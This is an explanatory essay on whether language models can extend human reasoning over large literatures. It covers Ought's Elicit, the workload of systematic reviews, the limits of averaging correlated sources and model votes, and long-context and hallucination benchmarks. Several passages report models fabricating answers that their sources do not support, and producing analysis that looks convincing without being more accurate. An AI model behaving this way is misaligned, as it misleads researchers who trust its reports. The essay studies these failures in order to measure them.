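# Can language models extend human reasoning beyond what people can read and weigh, and what would show it?

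## The claim and the human limits behind it

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a given text continues. Summarising a paper, answering a question and sorting documents into categories can all be framed as text prediction, so one model can do all of them. Since OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large model, in June 2020, developers have used such models to build tools that find, summarise and compare scientific studies. These tools may only save time, or they may let people reach conclusions they could not have reached otherwise. The difference matters most when the evidence on a question runs to thousands of papers, more than one person can weigh.

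### Ought's argument

Ought, a machine-learning lab, made an early and explicit case for the more ambitious view in *Elicit*, its 2022 plan for a research assistant of the same name. Ought wanted to "automate and scale open-ended reasoning", including qualitative research, long-term forecasting and planning. It wrote that language models can "read and evaluate more research, evidence, and reasoning steps than humanly possible". It argued that a shortage of good research holds back progress in many fields, and that software that applied researchers' best habits at a larger scale would ease the shortage. Ought planned to split research into steps that a person can follow and to train models on those steps, not only on the final answer, an approach called process supervision.

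It began with literature review, for three reasons. Around 30% of the researchers who signed up said they most needed help with this, by far the largest group. Knowing the current state of research is also almost a precondition for adding to it. And reviewers already had an explicit written method, so Ought could copy their steps and compare its output with finished reviews.

The 2022 product ranked papers by how likely they were to answer a user's question, wrote a one-sentence answer from each abstract, and pulled out details such as the sample and the outcome measured. About 1,500 people used it each month. Ought called its effect on the world's reasoning small so far, and floated three ways of measuring it:

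- Have people with different levels of expertise produce systematic reviews with Elicit, and see whether anyone can tell the results from reviews by experts.
- Use Elicit to update, then replicate, then write from scratch research reports like those of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities.
- Run a randomised controlled trial in which some people get Elicit for a research or reasoning task and others do not.

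Elicit has since left Ought and become an independent public benefit corporation. Its stated mission is now to "scale up good reasoning", and it defines good reasoning as reasoning that reliably arrives at true beliefs and good decisions. That is a stricter standard than the amount of text a system processes.

### Three claims in one sentence

Ought's phrase "read and evaluate" runs together things that can come apart. On its product page, Ought's *Elicit*, the lab went further and wrote that success would make researchers "vastly more productive and accurate". Three claims are in play:

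- The volume claim: a model can process more text or more reasoning steps than a person could.
- The accuracy claim: processing more makes the model's conclusion more accurate.
- The user claim: people who rely on the model reach truer beliefs or better decisions than they would without it.

Suppose 60 trials have tested a herbal sleep remedy. In 50 small trials, participants knew they were taking the remedy and reported better sleep. In the other 10, which were large, participants did not know what they were taking, and the remedy made no difference. A doctor with one free afternoon reads the 10 large trials and correctly concludes that the remedy does nothing. A model processes all 60, counts 50 against 10, and reports that the remedy works. The volume claim holds, since the model covered six times as many trials, but the accuracy claim fails because the extra 50 led it to the wrong conclusion.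 If the doctor then defers to the model and recommends the remedy, the user claim fails too.

The model's report in this example might well impress her, since it has 60 references and she had ten. Plausible-looking analysis is output that readers rate as good even though its conclusions are no more accurate than those they would have had without it. Elicit's founders have worried about this. Elicit warns on its mission page that it is easier to train AI systems to produce outputs that look good than outputs that are well reasoned. In an essay for the OECD, Byun and Stuhlmüller, both then at Ought, wrote that models might become good enough to speed up writing but not to evaluate arguments and evidence. Academic careers reward publication, so researchers who used the models to turn out weak papers would then gain an advantage over slower, more careful colleagues.

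Ought had already run into a small case of this problem. Given a whole abstract, GPT-3 sometimes wrote a one-sentence answer that the abstract did not support. When Ought trained the model further on examples of the task, its answers became more relevant and easier to understand, but at first the fabrication got worse. Later rounds of training on better examples reduced the fabrication, but as of 2022 Ought had not solved it.

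This affects the choice of test. If a judge cannot tell an Elicit-assisted review from an expert's, that shows only that the two look alike, and analysis that is merely plausible could pass the same test. Redoing a GiveWell-style report gives better evidence of accuracy, provided that someone compares the conclusions and that the original was right. Only the randomised trial directly tests the user claim, and only if the experimenters measure whether people's beliefs are true or how good their decisions are. User satisfaction is not a substitute for either measure. In Ought's survey of February 2022, 45% of respondents said they would be "very disappointed" if Elicit went away, which suggests that they valued the product but provides almost no evidence about any of the three claims.

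### The stages of a systematic review

Much of the evidence on these claims comes from systematic reviews, which find, select, appraise and combine all research on a question by a method fixed in advance. One project in *Technology-assisted title and abstract screening for systematic reviews* (Gates, Johnson and Hartling, 2018) shows the scale of the work. A Canadian team wanted to know which drugs help infants up to 24 months old with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, and accepted only randomised trials comparing a drug with a placebo or another drug.

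Reviewers, often with a librarian, first write queries for several databases and remove duplicate records. They search widely because later stages can discard irrelevant papers but cannot recover ones the search missed. The bronchiolitis search returned 5,893 records. Designing and running searches takes skill, and *It takes longer than you think*, a survey of medical librarians, found that the librarian's tasks in a review took 26.9 hours on average.

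Screening means deciding which of these records belong in the review. Two people separately read each title and abstract. They then read the full text of any record that either of them wants to keep or is unsure about. In the bronchiolitis project, 520 records passed the abstract stage and 155 passed the full-text stage.

Sensitivity is the share of eligible studies that a screener, whether a person or a program, correctly keeps, and specificity is the share of ineligible studies that the screener correctly rejects. A program that kept 150 of 155 eligible studies and rejected 5,000 of 5,738 ineligible ones would have a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 87.1%. Somebody would have to read the 738 wrongly kept records, while the five wrongly rejected trials would drop out of the answer without anyone noticing. The overall percentage of correct decisions hides this difference, because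 a program that rejected every record would be right 97% of the time but find no eligible studies.

In data extraction, reviewers copy the facts they need from each study, such as who took part, what dose they received and what happened to them. They also match papers that report the same trial, so they don't count the same patients twice.

Reviewers then judge each study's risk of bias, which is how far its design or conduct could have distorted its result. They check whether patients were assigned to the treatment at random, whether patients and doctors knew who had it, how many people dropped out, and whether the investigators reported every outcome they measured. This stage would have helped with the sleep remedy.

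Synthesis combines the studies' results, either in words or by meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average. In the simplest form of meta-analysis, each study's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error (the statistical uncertainty of its result). Suppose one trial finds that a drug shortens hospital stays by 2 days, with a standard error of 1 day, and another finds no effect, with a standard error of half a day. The weights are 1 and 4, and the combined estimate is (1 × 2 + 4 × 0) / 5, or 0.4 days. The weights account for precision but not bias, so a large flawed trial still gets a large weight and biases the average.

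Last, reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence, meaning how much confidence the studies as a whole deserve. Many use GRADE, which has four levels from high to very low. They lower the rating when, for instance, the studies have serious flaws, their results conflict, or their participants differ from the people the question is about.

### What people can manage

Researchers published about 3.5 million science and engineering articles in 2024, up from 2.2 million in 2014, according to *Discovery* (2026) from NCSES, the US government's statistical office for science. Health sciences made up 22% of the 2024 total, or roughly 776,000 articles. Some of the growth since 2014 comes from paper mills, businesses that produce fake articles and sell places on the author list.

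Reading has not grown to match. Tenopir, King and colleagues (2015) surveyed faculty at five US universities in 2012 and found that they read an average of 20.66 articles a month. *Seeking, Reading, and Use of Scholarly Articles* (Tenopir, Christian and Kaufman, 2019) reports almost 20 a month for respondents to an international survey in 2018. The surveys covered different people, so the comparison is rough, but both figures come to about 240 articles a year.

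The work needed to answer one question properly is a more telling limit than the size of the whole literature, since nobody needs to read everything. *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (Borah, Brown and colleagues, 2017) examined 195 published reviews of medical treatments from a public registry. The average review had five authors and took 67.3 weeks from its registered start to publication. Searches returned between 27 and 92,020 records, and the reviewers included about 3% of what they found. The 67 weeks include time in journal queues and time the reviewers spent on other jobs. For working time, Borah and colleagues cite Allen and Olkin's analysis of logs from 37 reviews by specialists at a private company. The median was 1,110 hours, or about 28 forty-hour weeks.

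Teams also underestimate how long a systematic review takes. For reviews of animal experiments, *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* reports a median of 11.5 months from start to journal submission, though the teams had planned on 6.8.

The hours do not fall where one might expect. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, give estimates of the minutes that one reviewer spends on each record at three stages. Applied to the bronchiolitis project, they come to 286 hours for one person:

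| Stage | Records | Minutes per record | Hours for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles and abstracts | 5,893 | 0.9 | 88 |
| Full texts | 520 | 7 | 61 |
| Data extraction | 155 | 53 | 137 |

Extraction takes the longest, although it involves the fewest papers. A tool that only screens abstracts would save less than a third of these hours.

People also make mistakes at this work. Wang and colleagues examined 25 reviews from one US centre, covering 139,467 records, and found that 10.76% of single reviewers' decisions on abstracts disagreed with the final list of included studies. This figure overstates the problem because it counts as an error every abstract that a reviewer kept and the full text later ruled out. It also misses any study that both reviewers wrongly rejected. The trial *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* measured the more serious error,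 rejecting a relevant study. Across 24,942 decisions by 280 participants, the sensitivity of one person working alone, meaning the share of relevant studies they kept, was 86.6%. Testers usually score a program using human decisions as the reference standard, so some of the program's apparent errors will be errors in the standard.

The volume claim is easiest to see in a single large case. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes a model-based system, otto-SR, that reproduced and updated twelve reviews with 146,276 citations between them in two days. Gates and colleagues put human screening at 30 seconds or more per record. At exactly 30 seconds:

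146,276 × 30 seconds = 4,388,280 seconds

4,388,280 / 3,600 = about 1,219 hours

One person would need 30 forty-hour weeks to read the titles and abstracts once, before opening any full papers. The true figure is probably higher. Devane, Clarke and colleagues timed two reviewers in *Citation screening in systematic reviews* and got 120 minutes per 100 citations, or 72 seconds per citation. At that rate, one pass takes 2,926 hours, and the usual two independent passes take 5,851.

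Still, "humanly possible" is ambiguous. Human teams had published all twelve reviews before any model worked on them, but no one could do the same work alone in two days, or do it for every question that deserves it. The volume claim is about one person's time and about cost, and in that form the arithmetic makes it hard to dispute.

### How a model covers the same ground

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (word pieces). If an abstract averages about 350 tokens, the abstracts for all 146,276 citations would total some 51 million tokens, and a window of one million would hold fewer than 3,000 of them. If a full paper averages 10,000 tokens, the same window would hold only a hundred, and the bronchiolitis review included 155. A large window alone is not enough to process a large literature, so developers add two other techniques.

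One is retrieval, which selects the text that goes into the window. A common form, semantic search, uses a model to turn every document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then embeds the user's question in the same way and returns the documents with the closest embeddings. In 2022 Ought was building such an index of 200 million abstracts and 66 million full papers. Unlike keyword search, semantic search can find a paper that shares no words with the question. Byun and Stuhlmüller point out that a researcher may otherwise spend hours or days finding the phrase that another field uses for the same idea. But a paper ranked below the cut-off never reaches the model, however long the model's window is.

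The other technique is to call the model many times in parallel, with a small piece of the work in each call. Whether one abstract describes a randomised trial does not depend on any other abstract, so the model can check thousands of them at the same time. At one second per call, 146,276 calls would take almost 41 hours one after another, but about 24 minutes in a hundred parallel streams. Ought's engineers recorded which tasks depended on which others, and their software ran everything else at once.

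Ought gave the example of a researcher who asks how caffeine affects longevity. Elicit would:

1. retrieve the 1,000 papers most likely to bear on the question, even indirectly;
2. drop those published before a cut-off date;
3. go through the remaining titles and abstracts for relevant randomised trials;
4. find each trial's sample size and drop trials with fewer than 100 participants;
5. drop trials on animals.

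The researcher could change any of these steps beforehand and inspect each one afterwards.

The system then has to combine the separate outputs into one answer, which is called aggregation. It can count the yes and no answers, compute a weighted average, or pass all the extracted findings to one more model call that writes a summary. A call given a single abstract can't detect that another trial contradicts it, so studies have to be weighed against each other at this stage. Earlier mistakes carry over, so if the model misread a sample size in step 4, a good trial is missing from the summary. Ought listed the build-up of such small errors among its unsolved problems.

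## Theory: what more sources and more steps can add

A system that has read a thousand papers still has to combine them into one answer. Probability theory limits how much extra papers and extra steps of reasoning can improve that answer. Both limits bear on the accuracy claim and apply to human readers as much as to models.

### Studies that err together

Averaging studies works because their errors partly cancel. If one trial overestimates a drug's effect and another underestimates it, the mean of the two is usually closer to the truth. The errors cancel less when studies tend to err in the same direction, as they may if they use the same questionnaire, recruit similar patients or draw on the same database.

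Suppose n studies estimate the same quantity, each with variance σ² (the average squared size of its random error). Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two studies: 0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical. The variance of a sum is the sum of the n variances plus a covariance, rσ², for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs:

variance of the sum = nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²

The mean is the sum divided by n, which divides the variance by n²:

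variance of the mean = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The mean of m independent studies would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent studies:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, 20 studies count as 6.9 independent ones (20/2.9), and 1,000 count as 9.9 (1,000/100.9). The effective number never exceeds 1/r.

| Studies read | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
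|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.8 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper bounds on that number "remarkably low". *Phantom Evidence* (2026), on how generative AI produces false positives in science, derives the same formula and adds that readers can't see this limit when a report leads with its number of positive results. Readers will also be overconfident, because someone who treats 1,000 studies as independent when r is 0.1 will report a margin of error ten times too narrow.

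The values of r here are illustrative, and the formula assumes that all pairs of studies are equally correlated. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026), a paper on price experiments, shows that no other weighting beats the simple average under that assumption. In real literatures, some papers are more closely correlated than others. Suppose nine papers come from one laboratory, with a correlation of 0.9 between them, and a tenth comes from an unconnected laboratory. The nine are together worth 1.1 independent papers. A simple average of all ten gives the first laboratory nine-tenths of the weight and is worth only 1.3 papers, whereas the best weighting is worth 2.1. Another hundred papers from the first laboratory would add only about 0.01 to that, so the reader gains far more from noticing which papers come from the same laboratory.

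### A bias that every study shares

Return to the sleep remedy, which does nothing but seemed to work in trials whose participants knew they were taking it. Suppose that knowing adds 20 minutes to the sleep people report, and that each small trial also has a random error with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. If the random errors are independent, averaging n of these trials gives:

mean squared error = 20² + 30²/n

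Only the random part shrinks. A typical reader who averages the trials and calculates a 95% interval would get the following results:

| Trials averaged | Estimated extra sleep, in minutes |
|---|---|
| 5 | −6 to 46 |
| 50 | 12 to 28 |
| 1,000 | 18 to 22 |

The true answer is zero. Someone who reads five trials cannot rule that out, but someone who reads 50 wrongly does, because the extra trials increase the reader's confidence without reducing their shared bias.

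Correlated errors similarly limit what more reading can add. If n sources have errors with variance σ² and pairwise correlation r, the variance of their mean is rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n. Reading more sources shrinks only the second term, because the first comes from an error that the whole literature shares.

### What wide reading can still find

A reader can do more with a thousand papers than average their estimates. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) distinguishes tasks that call for averaging many estimates from tasks in which one success is enough. In the second kind, if each of N independent tries succeeds with probability q, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, which keeps rising towards 1 as N grows.

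Suppose one paper in 500 is decisive, perhaps because it reports a large trial whose participants didn't know which treatment they received. Someone who reads 20 papers at random has a 4% chance of finding at least one such paper, compared with 86% for someone who reads 1,000. People choose what to read, so a good search narrows the gap, but reading more still helps if the reader can recognise a decisive paper. A model that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary papers as decisive would raise about ten false alarms in those 1,000, which would contain only about two decisive papers.

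Finding duplicated data also requires comparing papers, because someone who reads only one of two articles about the same patients can't notice the duplication. A thousand papers make 499,500 pairs, which software can compare by sample size, dates and hospital.

Wide reading can even expose a flaw that many studies share, as long as some lack it. Suppose the ten large sleep-remedy trials, which hid the treatment, each have a random error of 10 minutes. With 50 small trials and ten large ones, the gap between the two averages is about 20 minutes with a standard error of 5.3, too large to attribute to chance. With five small trials and one large one, the standard error is 16.7 minutes, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. If every trial had the flaw, comparing their results wouldn't reveal it, although someone who read their methods might still spot it.

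Reading more studies can make a conclusion more accurate if the reader uses them to find how the studies differ, but it soon stops helping if the reader only counts or averages them.

### Chains of steps

One wrong line may ruin a long calculation, while a review can still be sound if one paper is misread. If each of s steps is right with probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and any error ruins the result, the chain is right with probability p^s. At p = 0.99, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time and one of 1,000 steps 0.004% of the time. To have an even chance of completing a million steps correctly, a model could make no more than about one error in 1.5 million steps.

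The formula p^s is pessimistic for many tasks, since a later step may catch an earlier mistake and some steps are riskier than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) questions the simple exponential and focuses on errors at key tokens, where a line of reasoning goes wrong. Experiments have to measure how quickly models' accuracy falls over long chains, but p^s shows why a small error rate can't be ignored.

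One remedy is to repeat each step several times and vote on the answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) do this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They sample answers to a step until one leads every other by k votes, then move on to the next step.

How often does the right answer win? Assume the worst case, in which each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to a single rival. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. It contains w wrong votes and w + k right ones, so it has probability p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping every vote produces a mirror image in which the rival wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). Whatever w is, the original is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio therefore holds between all the ways of winning and all the ways of losing. As one side always wins in the end:

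probability that a step succeeds = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power s gives the chance of completing the chain. For p = 0.99 and 1,048,575 steps:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that one step fails | Average votes per step | Chance of no error in the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | about 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.0 | about 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.1 | 34% |
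| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

One extra vote per step turns probable failure into near-certain success. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer chains need few extra votes per step. Less reliable models need many more. For a 90% chance of completing the same chain, a model that is right 90% of the time needs a lead of 8 and about 10 votes per step, while one that is right 60% of the time needs a lead of 40 and about 200 votes per step. If the model is right only 50% of the time, no lead is enough.

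The voting also has to happen at every small step. If one call covered 1,000 steps at p = 0.99, two calls would almost never agree on all 1,000, and by Meyerson and colleagues' formulas the job would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

### A million moves without an error

The team tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In tests from earlier in 2025, leading reasoning models could solve the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

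Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a fixed strategy, but no other moves from the game. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it. The model returned a move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next call.

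Meyerson and colleagues first measured error rates on a sample of steps. Relatively small models did about as well as more advanced reasoning models, and the error rate hardly changed as they added disks. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini because it had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models for a 95% chance of success. In two runs over 10,000 steps, it got no step wrong both times. They set k at 3, which would probably have failed at p = 0.99. But the model's short answers were wrong about one time in 1,000, and at that rate the formula gives a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle.

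They also discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, though other developers might have repaired it. About one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, often because the model had started repeating itself.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most steps took three votes, but step 10,241 took 18. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from the bottom up, and at this step some answers treated the bottom disk of one peg as the top one and proposed an illegal move. Two of these wrong answers proposed the same move but wrote the resulting position differently, so the software counted them as different answers. If they had matched, their votes would have counted together against the right answer.

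The first two votes gave another sign of correlated errors. If errors were independent, both votes should have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole run. This happened far more often when the team counted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of answer made it less frequent, and may have been essential to the result.

The experiment is good evidence for the volume claim as it applies to steps. A person making one move a second without sleep would need 12 days and would have to avoid every mistake. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether more steps lead to better conclusions, because the prompt supplied the strategy and a short computer program can solve the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They say they studied execution, meaning carrying out a plan, rather than the insight needed to devise one.

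### When the step is a judgement about evidence

The method requires steps fixed in advance, software that can tell when two answers match, and a right answer that is at least as likely as any wrong one. Parts of a systematic review come close to meeting these conditions. For example, whether an abstract describes a randomised trial is a fixed yes-or-no question, and a sample size is a number that software can compare.

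Weighing a body of evidence is harder to plan in advance, because what to check next depends on what the reader has found. If many patients dropped out of a trial, someone should ask whether the sickest left first, and a plan written before reading the trial may not include that question. Meyerson and colleagues tried a version that plans its own steps. Some model calls proposed ways to split a problem, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, it solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But multiplication splits neatly into smaller sums, and the team leaves open whether other important problems do.

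It is also hard to tell when two answers match. Two runs may both call the evidence weak for incompatible reasons, or give the same reason in different words. Asking for one of GRADE's four levels of certainty makes the answers easy to match, but the runs then vote only on the label, not on the reasons for it. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using another model call to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, but that call can also be wrong.

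The most important condition is that the right answer is likelier than any wrong one, because otherwise voting makes the result worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Voting until one answer leads by 3 cuts accuracy from 40% to 23%, and waiting for a lead of 10 cuts it to 2%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* proves more generally that, in simple votes, the right answer becomes almost certain to win as votes accumulate if it is likelier than every wrong answer, and almost certain to lose if any wrong answer is likelier.

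Most mistakes in the puzzle were slips that another try would avoid, but a mistake about evidence can be the model's usual answer. If a model tends to settle the sleep question by counting 50 favourable trials against 10 unfavourable ones, it will mostly do the same when asked a hundred times.

### Why repeated runs confirm a shared mistake

Repeated runs of one model are independent in the narrow sense that no run receives the others' answers. But they all draw from the same set of probabilities, determined by the model's training and the wording of the question. More runs show more precisely which answer the model is most likely to give, and that answer may be false. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) says the consensus "reflects the belief of the shared model, not the shared evidence".

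A model answering yes-or-no questions might be right nine times in ten on the easy 70% and four times in ten on the hard 30%. A single run would get 75% of the questions right. Taking the majority answer from five runs would raise accuracy to 79%, but with 25 runs it would fall back to 75%. With unlimited runs it would fall to 70%, because the majority would be wrong on every hard question. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier research that found accuracy rising and then falling like this as calls increased, and that also attributed the pattern to a mixture of easy and hard questions.

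The formula for correlated studies also applies here. Across all the questions, the correlation between two runs being right is 0.28, so even a million runs would estimate the share of right votes no more precisely than 3.6 independent voters would. This limits precision but doesn't necessarily make the majority wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that voting still converges on the truth if shared causes never push the chance of a right answer below half. If they do so on some questions, the share of those questions sets an error rate that extra votes can't remove.

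In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether voting improves models' answers to questions of fact, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasting. They took 25 samples per question from each of five open models at each of two temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are), and tried five ways of combining the answers. None consistently beat a single sample. Raising the temperature changed the leading answer in only 2.9% of cases. The current leading models are stronger than these and should get more questions right, but voting would still fail on any questions they usually get wrong.

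Voting has a better record in mathematics. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues credit this to verifiers, such as proof checkers, that reject wrong answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because majority voting without a verifier raised scores on a set of school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points in work that *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites. Reasoning can go wrong in many places, and if the wrong answers differ from one another, the right answer can get the most votes without a majority.

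Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

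Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The reference standard was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

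That explanation is less plausible for legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The vote therefore missed an available correct answer on about 14% of the questions, much as counting papers can miss the rare decisive one.

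Debate between models is a different sort of check. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) leaves it out of its theory of error correction because the messages can be "persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong".

New evidence can sometimes change a wrong answer that a model would only repeat if asked again. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked a small model medical exam questions eight times each. It gave the same answer all eight times on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers were wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of its unanimous answers were wrong. The researchers then had the model search for documents that contradicted its answer and use them to try again. Across their tests, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning that the original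 may be wrong, but most wrong answers did not change.

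## Controlled tests of long reading and long chains of steps

The size of a context window shows how much text a model can take in, but not how well the model uses it. To measure that, researchers write questions with known answers, then lengthen the input or add steps. These tests mainly address the volume claim, because a model that takes in 1,000 items but can't answer a question about all of them has hardly processed them. They test the accuracy claim only in part, because the answer follows from the text and the model doesn't have to judge whether the text is true.

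### Why one planted fact is a weak test

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a researcher hides one fact, such as a number, in a long unrelated text and asks the model for it. Leading models now do this reliably in texts of more than a million tokens. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) explain in *Recursive Language Models* that this result is limited because there is still only one fact to find, however long the text gets. Other tasks take more work as the text grows. With 2,000 abstracts instead of 1,000, a model has twice as many abstracts to judge if it is counting randomised trials, and four times as many pairs to compare if it is looking for duplicates.

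Looking up one trial's sample size is like finding a fact planted in a long text. Counting how many of the 60 sleep-remedy trials hid which treatment people received is aggregation. This is closer to reviewing evidence because the total depends on every trial, and one mistake can make it wrong.

### How OOLONG works

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) built *OOLONG*, a two-part test of aggregation. For the synthetic part, they took ten collections of short texts already labeled by category, such as news items sorted by topic. They strung items together to fill about 95% of a target length, gave each item a date and a user number, and left out the labels. Input lengths double from 1,000 tokens up to 4 million. A 128,000-token input can hold more than 1,300 news items.

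Some questions ask which category is most common or how many items it contains. Others ask about the items from particular users, or whether a category became more common after a certain date. Each length has 400 test questions. To make each item easy on its own, the team removed any that two modest models both put in the wrong category.

The realistic part uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons. Fans had counted the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand, and their counts served as the reference standard. Inputs range from one episode, at about 55,000 tokens, to 24 episodes, at 1.3 million. This material is harder to cut into independent pieces, because the players may discuss one spell over many turns or revise an event later. A reviewer has a similar problem when several papers report the same trial.

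An answer that is a category, date or user has to match exactly. A numerical answer gets partial credit:

score = 0.75^(size of the error)

An answer that is off by one earns 0.75, and one that is off by ten earns 0.06. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the 20 models:

| Model | Synthetic, 8,000 tokens | Synthetic, 32,000 | Synthetic, 128,000 | Realistic, 55,000 | Realistic, 175,000 |
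|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |

Fifteen models have a score on the synthetic part at 128,000 tokens, and only Gemini 3 Pro's is above 50.

The scoring formula may account for some of this fall. A count that is 1% too low scores 0.75 when the correct count is 100, but 0.06 when it is 1,000. Longer inputs tend to have larger counts, so a model with the same percentage error would still score lower on them. For many reviews, a 1% error in a count would hardly matter.

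### Where the answers go wrong

A model could fail by putting items in the wrong category, or by losing track of them when it selects and counts. To see which mattered more, Bertsch and colleagues reran four models with the correct label printed beside each item. Scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger on long inputs, so most of the difficulty lay in identifying the relevant items and combining them. But the team had chosen items that were easy to label. Labelling could cause more of the errors in a real review, because judging whether a trial's dropouts biased its result is much harder than telling sports news from business news.

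Some low scores come from missing answers. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned nothing for 64% of the synthetic questions, and Gemini 3 Pro did the same for 45%. GPT-5.2 often declined to answer, saying the task was impossible. It attempted 32% of the questions at that length and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. GPT-5.2 scores lower overall because it attempted fewer questions, but a reviewer may prefer a refusal to a wrong count.

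Extra reasoning helped less as inputs grew. Bertsch and colleagues ran GPT-5-nano, a small model, at low and high reasoning effort. High effort scored better on short inputs, but it made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens and did slightly worse at 256,000. They suggest that the model has room to label every item in turn only when the input is short. They compared these settings on only one model, so larger models might still benefit.

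GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower with a keyword search tool than when it read the transcripts directly. With the tool, it could look things up in one or two episodes over five rounds. A search can find mentions of a spell, but the count is wrong if the search misses any.

### Invented answers

In a review, a model may also report a figure that none of the papers contains. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured this with documents generated from a database of invented facts, so every question had a known answer. Some questions could be answered from one document, and others required counting, adding or comparing across documents. A third set asked about people or things that did not exist, or about details that a document left out.

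Roig tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though only 11 could take the longest input. As inputs grew, accuracy fell most on aggregation questions. Qwen3 Coder 480B scored 93% on both aggregation and single-document questions at 32,000 tokens, but at 200,000 tokens it scored 61% on aggregation and 82% on single documents. Every model tested at that length invented answers to more than 10% of the questions that had no answer. Even at its best settings, GLM 4.6 did so for 7% of these questions at the shortest length and 70% at the longest.

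A model can be good at finding facts and still invent others. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the single-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens, yet made up answers to 53% of the questions that had none. A data extraction test would miss this fault if it covered only details that the papers report. Roig works at an AI company, Kamiwaza AI, and tested none of the leading closed models, which may invent less.

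### Length alone

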